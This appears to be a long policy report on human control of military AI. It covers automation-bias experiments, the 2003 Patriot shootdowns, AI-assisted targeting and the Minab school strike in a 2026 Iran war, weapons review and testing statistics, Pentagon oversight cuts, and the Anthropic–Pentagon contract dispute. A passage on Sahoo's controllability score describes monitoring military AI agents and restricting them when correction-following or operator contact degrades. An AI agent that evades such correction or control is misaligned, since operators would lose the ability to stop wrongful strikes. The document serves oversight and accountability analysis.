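Some supporters of control accept that it could put armed forces at a disadvantage. Grounded Curiosity suggests that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed, which could mean losing some engagements to a less careful enemy. This is more candid than claiming that control has no drawbacks. Supporters also hope that a treaty would restrain countries that don't sign it. Article 36 expected a ban to stigmatise the weapons, and the ICRC points out that states banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. But a similar ban would be harder to achieve for autonomous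 weapons, because a drone that still works under jamming is probably far more useful to an army than a blinding laser.

### Turning control into something measurable

Several works from 2025 and 2026 try to turn these loose standards into something that inspectors can check.

The simplest method is a checklist. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command, uses one with six items from the legal scholars Boutin and Woodcock. People should understand how the system works in its surroundings, be able to monitor its reliability and confirm that it is usable and working. They should also define the rules for using it, set precise objectives, targets and restrictions, and be able to judge whether its use is legal. The paper finds that standard army procedures already give commanders acceptable, though not absolute, control. An inspector could look for evidence of each item,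 but the list doesn't specify how much understanding or monitoring is enough.

Two other proposals use scores. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), written for cyber weapons, combines five scores: how well people can understand the system, predict it, override it and audit it afterwards, and how much time they have to intervene. The ability to override has the largest weight, 0.30. The pass mark is the lowest score at which a system can still meet two legal constraints, on proportionality and distinction. Any system below the mark therefore breaks at least one of them, but a system above it could still be unlawful. The weights are also a matter of choice, and the paper acknowledges finding no published study that supports a particular set.

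*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes giving military AI agents a score that changes during the mission. The score is the lowest of six measures, including how well the agent follows corrections and how recently it synchronised with its operator. As the score falls, the agent is first limited to reversible actions and finally to a preset safe behaviour.

Adding the scores can give a very different result from taking the lowest one. A weapon that nobody can stop but that is perfect in every other respect would score 0.70 under the first method, if the weights add up to 1. It would score zero under Sahoo's method if that method also included a measure of whether the weapon can be stopped.

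Under Sahoo's rules, an agent that misses a scheduled check-in may take only reversible actions until it regains contact. Destroying a vehicle is not reversible, so the jammed search drone could keep looking but not fire. This restriction is far clearer than the three national policies, but it would remove the main military reason for building the drone. Sahoo's only demonstration is an invented surveillance mission, so nobody yet knows whether such a score would work in combat.

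Numbers can't show whether the person in charge is paying attention. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) argues that the word "meaningful" lets armies count a kill switch that nobody ever touches as human control. He prefers "mindful" control, which requires the user to be present, alert and ready to doubt the machine. After a bad strike, investigators could ask whether the user met that standard. Designers could also build part of the standard into the controls. For example, users could be required to confirm from other sources that no civilians are near a target before approving an attack, though a tired operator might still click through that step without looking.

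## How well do people supervise AI targeting in practice?

An operator who clicks through a safety check without looking shows one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a timber lorry that the software has labelled a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something, such as a real launcher, because the software raised no alarm.

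People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Teaching crews only to distrust software would replace some errors with others.

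### Two experiments with aircraft

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, co-authored two of the most relevant experimental studies. The earlier one, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including France, the UK and the US.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, with some features hidden. After most answers they received advice from a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI. The researchers described this adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and randomly made the advice right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

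Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching in response to the AI was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent towards the middle of the scale and 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Participants who had got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

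Switching isn't the same as automation bias, though, because about half of the advice was correct. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. The survey dates from 2022, so its participants had much less experience of AI than people have now.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. To isolate errors of commission, they looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. When the AI gave wrong advice, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

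Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result is encouraging, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The researchers suggest that military education explains the result, yet knowledge of AI did not predict errors once they separated cadets from civilians. The experiment therefore can't show which part of a cadet's training helped, or whether the academy attracts more careful people. It also could not detect errors of omission.

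Cadets and civilians failed to follow correct AI advice about equally often, in 44 to 45 per cent of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include many in which participants had already chosen the same answer as the AI and had nothing to change. For a similar reason, cadets who started with the right answer may have abandoned it somewhat more often than 8.3 per cent of the time.

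Neither experiment resembles a long shift spent reviewing targets from software that is usually right. That difference may matter, because a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If the same is true of targeting, users will be less likely to catch each mistake as the software improves, although it will make fewer of them.

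### What large numbers do to checking

The more targets software proposes, the less time a team of officers can spend checking each one. Suppose a team of 20, about the size of the Army team that CSET described working with Maven, and each officer checks targets for ten hours a day. If the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, each target gets 12 minutes of one officer's time. At 3,000 a day, the number one European general wants to identify, each gets four minutes, and at 10,000 each gets 72 seconds.

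These figures are high estimates, calculated as if nobody took a break and only one officer checked each target. An officer might be able to compare an old satellite image with a new one in twelve minutes, but could do little more than read the software's summary in 72 seconds.

The quality of the alerts matters as much as the time. Suppose that software scans 10,000 objects, of which only 100 are lawful targets. It finds 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else:

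| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Everything else | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The software classifies 98 per cent of the objects correctly, but two-thirds of its alerts are wrong. Lawful targets are so rare that a small error rate among the other 9,900 objects produces more alerts than the targets do. If reviewers caught nine in ten false alarms, about 20 would still get through. Reviewers would also never see the five targets the software missed.

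A supplier's test could easily hide this problem. If half of the 10,000 test objects were targets, the same software would produce 4,750 correct alerts and only 100 false ones.

The 20 officers would have 41 minutes for each of the 293 alerts and could check them properly. If the software scanned 34 such areas a day, they would be back to 72 seconds per alert, and two alerts in three would still be wrong.

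Real software may be much less accurate than this example. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are old and don't separate missed targets from false alarms.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

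Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that supervision can fail even when a crew is able to hold fire. American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was returning to base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's descent matched the computer's broad criteria for such missiles, and it sent no signal identifying itself as friendly. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) gives a power failure in the aircraft's identification equipment as the likely reason for the missing signal.

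The crew had about a minute to decide and could have waited, but they believed the missile was heading for them. Their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat and had taught them too little about spotting false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the US, which made it harder to compare the computer's classification with what others could see.

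Before the second accident, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how an officer ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired, which the officer had not intended. The crew could have prevented the launch by leaving the launchers on standby.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures, including an organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in its 2005 report on Patriot. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced nine missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights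 for each missile attack, even a low rate of misidentification was likely to produce an error eventually.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The display was wrong and the crews had few ways to find that out, so telling them to pay closer attention would not have been enough.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

The US used Maven on a much larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, connected to the language model Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days.

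Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours, and that its tools "amplify human judgment" (Stanley, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helped leaders sift data in seconds but that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, Newswav reported. President Trump also told Time magazine that he wouldn't allow AI to make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026).

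Retired commanders have defended this use of AI. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Schogol that he favours using AI in target selection because it can sort through large amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, said the critical distinction was between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

That distinction is hard to apply without knowing what the people in the chain do. The Pentagon has not published how long reviewers spent on each target or how often they rejected a suggestion. If they rejected almost none, the software could have been excellent, or the reviewers could have stopped checking. Congress may not know either. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he didn't have a detailed enough view to know whether a person always approved strikes, and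 that he wasn't looking for such detail, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

Critics doubt that approval means much at this speed. The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that people tend to accept AI recommendations without corroborating them. Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that judgment could become a procedure instead of real reflection. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

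This appears to be the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None was from the Pentagon, so the department's case rests on statements such as Stanley's and Cooper's. The two sides don't directly contradict each other, since a person can approve every strike and still lack the time to judge any of them.

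A civilian death in an AI-assisted strike doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. After US strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a Central Command official said that Maven's computer vision had helped find the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. To blame the software, an investigator would also need to know what it had displayed and what the staff would have done without it.

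### The school in Minab

The same difficulty arises with the worst known targeting error of the Iran war. On the war's first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of those killed were children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182.

Trump first blamed Iran, but by 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the US responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the strike was probably due to an intelligence error. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

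The best-supported explanation is that nobody corrected an old record. The US had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval site before it became a school. In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official database that staff use to develop targets. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, writes that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late.

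A person could have found the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public information showed a school there and that satellite images revealed new walls and a separate entrance. But a reviewer who didn't compare current images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. US doctrine has an optional step called target vetting, in which specialists check the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

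The part that AI played is much less certain. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people. But in September Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, together with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline goes well beyond them, because the officials listed AI as only one of several causes and the Pentagon had published nothing.

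Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general and another former head of Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is likely, given the Pentagon's stated practice, but it is not a finding of the inquiry.

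The March and September accounts could both be largely right. The record was wrong before any AI used it, but software that put the site on a list of recommended targets could have made staff less inclined to question it.

"Overreliance" could also describe two different failures. An officer may have had time to check the recommendation but simply trusted it, which would be automation bias. Or commanders may have set a pace that left no time for checking, in which case the officer was following a bad procedure. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters. They think early reports that its operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the problem was the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Training officers to be sceptical helps with automation bias but does little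 to fix a bad procedure.

The inquiry could settle much of this, but its report was still unpublished in late October. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry, according to Egypt Independent, and sent the command a first version of the report in April. An official told KEYT that the delay since then was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, which needed further investigation. In March, House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams. Bloomberg's sources have suggested an answer to the first question, but officials have not publicly answered either.

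### What improves supervision

Independent checking has the best support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's answer and verify it themselves. The review covers people working with AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence about targeting. The Minab strike suggests that the check must also use different information, because a second officer looking at the same database entry would probably have approved the strike too.

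There is some evidence that training helps. The cadets made fewer errors than civilians, and the nine-country survey found that participants with little confidence in their own ability used advice more accurately if they knew more about AI. But neither study assigned training at random, so something else could explain these results. The Tornado accident suggests that it would be useful for crews to practise spotting false alarms as well as threats.

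Showing users how reliable the software is might also help. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. This shows that they noticed the label, but not that it improved their decisions, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the label. The civilians of the same age barely responded to it. Kahn and colleagues write that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or mentally demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

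More time may help staff supervise AI targeting, but only if they use it to look for new evidence. A minute was plainly too short for the crew in the Tornado case to resolve any doubts they had. In the nine-country survey, people relied more on advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds hid more of the aircraft as well as giving people less time, so they don't isolate the effect of time. None of the experiments described here tested the minutes or hours that targeting staff may have.

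The evidence on authority to refuse is weakest. The French ethics committee wants commanders to be free to reject a recommendation, and British rules let a responsible officer refuse to accept a system's risk. Neither experiment tested what happens when refusing has drawbacks, such as delaying an operation or annoying a superior. An armed force could find out by inserting known errors into the target queue during exercises and counting how many its officers reject.

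Since Minab, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person. Such a check could have drawn attention to the school at Minab. But staff who rely on these warnings may take the absence of one as proof that a building is military. That would be an error of omission, which the cadet experiment could not measure.

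## How are these weapons tested, legally reviewed and audited?

An officer checking targets can't tell from a single recommendation how often the software is wrong. Armed forces are supposed to measure the error rate in tests before they field a weapon. Their lawyers need the test results to judge whether troops can use the weapon lawfully, and auditors can check whether the forces carried out the testing and legal review properly.

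### What a weapon review must decide

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a government to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a government studies, develops, buys or adopts the weapon. If Britain bought an American drone, it would have to do its own legal review even if the Pentagon's lawyers had already approved the drone.

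Few AI weapons would be unlawful in every setting. The search drone might be lawful over an empty desert but not beside a town, so a useful review has to set conditions as well as approve or reject the weapon. A reviewer could, for example, approve the drone only for areas without civilian traffic. Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, argues that reviews can help commanders learn how to use AI lawfully.

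France and the UK are parties to the protocol, so Article 36 binds them. The US is not a party, and the article is not generally regarded as customary law that would bind it anyway. But the US was reviewing weapons before the protocol existed, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of the weapons it covers. The Pentagon can change its own policy, but France and the UK can't change the treaty by themselves.

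Article 36 does not require governments to publish their findings. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes who conducts reviews in Britain and the US and how, using information from the two governments. It covers nine countries but not France, although SIPRI records elsewhere that France joined Britain and the US in expert discussions of such reviews. In *UK weapon reviews* (2016), the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that governments have published little about the process and notes that reviews deal with classified information. An outsider can therefore learn how a British review is meant to work without learning what the lawyers concluded about a particular missile.

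The campaign group Article 36 (2016) reported that civil society organisations and a few states doubted that improving national reviews was the best way to deal with autonomous weapons. One weakness of these reviews is that each government judges its own weapons, largely in secret.

### When engineers retrain the software

Unlike a bomb, recognition software often changes after lawyers approve it. When engineers retrain it to spot launchers under a new kind of camouflage, they adjust the same internal numbers that it uses to recognise everything else. The new version may find more launchers but also start mistaking timber lorries for them. The lawyers' approval would then be based on test results that no longer describe the weapon.

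Fully reviewing every software update could leave troops with outdated software while the enemy adapts every few weeks. The US and Britain therefore reserve new reviews for "substantial" or "material" changes, but neither sets a numerical threshold.

A threshold for repeating legal review would probably work better if it were based on the weapon's behaviour rather than on how much code has changed. Engineers could run each new version through a fixed set of hard cases, such as marked ambulances and surrendering crews, and send the weapon back to the lawyers if it did worse on any of them. They would also need to keep those cases out of the training data, or the software might learn to pass them without handling similar cases any better.

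### Do lawyers review decision-support software?

Whether AI software needs a legal review depends on the country and the software. Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons. There is a reasonable argument for including software that ranks targets, because it can change how an army chooses what to bomb even though it doesn't release the bomb. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* says states must decide which military uses of AI to review and against which rules. Autonomous weapons fit the usual categories more easily than software for tasks such as logistics.

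France's ethics committee recommends a legal review whenever the armed forces adopt AI. In the US, rules other than Directive 3000.09 might require one for headquarters software that the directive does not cover. Britain's ethical risk rating under JSP 936 covers such software, but it is not a legal review under the treaty.

The Minab school strike is a good argument for reviewing such software. Lawyers reviewing only the missile would have found nothing wrong with it, but if they had reviewed the whole targeting process, they could have asked how old the records were and who had to check them.

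### From the simulator to the battlefield

Testing usually begins in simulation, where engineers can fly the search drone over thousands of simulated woods without losing an aircraft. They first run the software alone, then connect the drone's real computer and sensors and feed them artificial signals, which exposes faults that appear only in the hardware.

A simulation can be too easy. If its trees never hide half a vehicle, a drone may pass thousands of simulated trials and then fail in a real forest. Testers therefore have to compare the simulator's predictions with physical tests. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing (DOT&E) rejected one test plan and one broader testing plan because they had too little money or equipment for this comparison. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also says that recent electronic-warfare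 programmes for ships had only two enemy threat models that intelligence agencies had validated.

Next come field trials, in which ordinary troops, rather than the manufacturer's engineers, use the weapon on a range. Instruments record every vehicle's actual position, and testers compare these records with what the software reported. Testers also ask the operators about workload, fatigue and frustration, because a confusing display can cause a bad strike even when the software is right.

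Many trials fall short of this. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations it reported on in fiscal 2025, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, a similar split to the previous nine years. The figures cover all kinds of weapons, but some of the reasons are especially worrying for AI. Some systems reached troops before any operational test, and others differed from the version testers had examined.

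Next, a separate team plays the enemy. It hides launchers under nets, sets out decoys, jams the drone's radio link and sends false satellite signals, then changes tactics when the drone copes. Directive 3000.09 requires tests against an enemy who adapts, but US ranges lack some of the equipment for them. DOT&E asks for more jammers and radar transmitters, and for imitation enemy vehicles with realistic radar reflections, coatings, camouflage and decoys.

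Testing should continue after the weapon enters service, because the weather, the enemy and the software all change. The armed forces need to record what the software detected, compare it with what was really there, and look for new patterns of error. DOT&E wants to build diagnostic tools into software-heavy weapons for this purpose, and the Senate's proposed incident repository could collect the findings. A one-way attack drone is harder to monitor, because the impact destroys its records and jamming may stop it from sending them first.

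### How many trials are enough?

If the search drone completes every trial without attacking the wrong target, testers can calculate how high its true failure rate might still be.

Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that would make such a faultless run only 5 per cent likely:

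(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | 2 days |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 15 days |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 4 years |

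A drone that fails once in every 100 attacks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. An army that used such a drone 3,000 times could expect around 30 wrong attacks. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials if the drone never fails, or about 47,000 if it fails once.

These numbers also make retraining more awkward. Results for last month's software are useful evidence about this month's, but testers can't combine the two sets of trials unless they have reason to think the failure rate is the same. A supplier that updates a drone every month would never finish 30,000 field trials of one version.

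The calculation holds only for conditions like those in the tests. If testers wanted the same assurance for each of ten kinds of terrain and weather, they would need 300,000 flights. Frames from one video of one launcher do not count as independent trials, even if there are 30,000 of them, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause it in the next.

An enemy will look for the conditions in which the drone fails and create them as often as possible. A drone that rarely fails on the test range can still fail often in combat if a cheap decoy fools it every time.

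Testers can manage with fewer flights by choosing the most informative combinations of conditions instead of sampling them at random, and by combining field results with simulations they have checked against reality. DOT&E recommends both methods. A gun with fixed rules, like Phalanx, may also need fewer trials than a weapon with learned recognition. So the 3/*n* rule is not a reason to reject every weapon with fewer than 30,000 trials, but it is a good reason to distrust claims of a tiny error rate after a few hundred.

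### The GAO's study of Pentagon AI

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a study of how the Pentagon applies its AI principles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes "Responsible AI" as the Pentagon's way of making AI safe and trustworthy, which is also meant to speed its adoption. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work.

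Pentagon officials told the GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, but that the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents.

Nine of the ten organisations had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance. But four officials said the requirements for their systems weren't aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, said that the tenets came from a memo and were not binding rules, and that some projects were at an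 early stage.

Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and four said theirs had not. Almost any system that identifies targets carries some risk, so a team that reports none may not have looked hard enough.

The sample is too small to represent all 378 uses. Officials were describing their own projects, and they answered between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy put more emphasis on speed. The study is strong evidence of gaps in management, but it doesn't measure how often the systems make mistakes.

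The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division was also understaffed, with only three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026. A council meant to help parts of the department solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter. Officials from four organisations said working together would have helped them during that gap. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished.

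Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, gives two examples from the study. The Marine Corps couldn't use Responsible AI tools on classified systems, and the Air Force couldn't learn enough about the data or algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

The GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's responsibilities and meeting schedule, and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email, but a GAO representative told NPR that the department had not acted on them by 22 October. Pentagon officials had already told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation, so the division may not get more staff soon. The GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI.

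### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after inadequately tested weapons such as the M16 rifle had failed in combat. The office approves the armed services' test plans and judges the results, but doesn't run most trials itself. It also reports to Congress, which gives it some protection from officials who want a weapon in service quickly.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support. According to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he did so because an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require and that slowed the fielding of the best weapons. He also expected the changes to save more than $300 million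 a year. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), lawmakers complained in August 2026 that they had still not received an analysis to support the decision.

The office had 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives a lower starting count. The posts in its table add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, so the office has regained some posts but still has only about half as many as in May 2025.

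The number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, but officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told the GAO that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Breaking Defense lists electronic warfare among the gaps in expertise, which makes it harder to test drones against jamming.

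Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more fast-track purchasing programmes, but by February 2026 it covered only 15 of about 110. Some of the office's staff feared that the armed services might use this route to avoid testing requirements. New drones and AI software could easily escape scrutiny this way, since speed is one of their main selling points.

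The GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. The share of tests that DOT&E judged adequate also held steady in fiscal 2025, but the cuts came only four months before that year ended, so the figures can't yet show their full effect.

The public has also lost easy access to the results. On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. A defence official said foreign enemies could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of US weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That risk is real, but the reports were unclassified and anyone could have copied them for years. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, thinks the removal breaks laws that require the Pentagon to publish unclassified versions. In mid-August it found that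 anyone who knew the files' exact addresses could still open them.

### Outside scrutiny in Britain and France

The House of Lords inquiry and the French Senate report also examined military AI from outside, but dealt mostly with policy, organisation and cost.

The British and French defence ministries do much of the technical checking themselves. Britain's yearly statements of ethical assurance go to a senior civil servant, and France's SANGRIA unit, which assesses algorithms, belongs to the agency that develops them. Internal reviewers can see classified data that outsiders can't, but they may find it harder to criticise a project their own ministry wants.

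Test results are the biggest gap in the public evidence. The parliamentary accounts of Project Asgard and Pendragon contain none, and the published accuracy figures for Maven don't measure how well staff caught its mistakes. Outsiders can't apply even the simple 3/*n* calculation to these systems without knowing the number of trials, the conditions and the failures.

Governments have good reason to keep secret exactly which decoy defeats a drone. Without helping an enemy fool a sensor, they could still publish how many weapons their lawyers reviewed each year, how many the lawyers rejected or restricted, and how many systems entered service before operational testing was complete.

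## Can AI companies limit how armed forces use their models?

A supplier may know more about how a model fails than the armed force that buys it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, wanted to keep a contract term that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. Citing its own training and testing, it told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for that use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The dispute became public in February 2026, and two federal courts have since reached opposite results.

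### The contract and the two refused uses

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

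By January 2026, Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while those two limits were in force.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

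Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare still allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in many ways. Claude's work with Maven was within the limit as long as people approved the attacks. Anthropic was refusing a further step, in which Claude would by itself identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for attack and launch the strike.

### From negotiation to blacklist

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

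If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Claude was still connected to Maven when the war with Iran began the following day.

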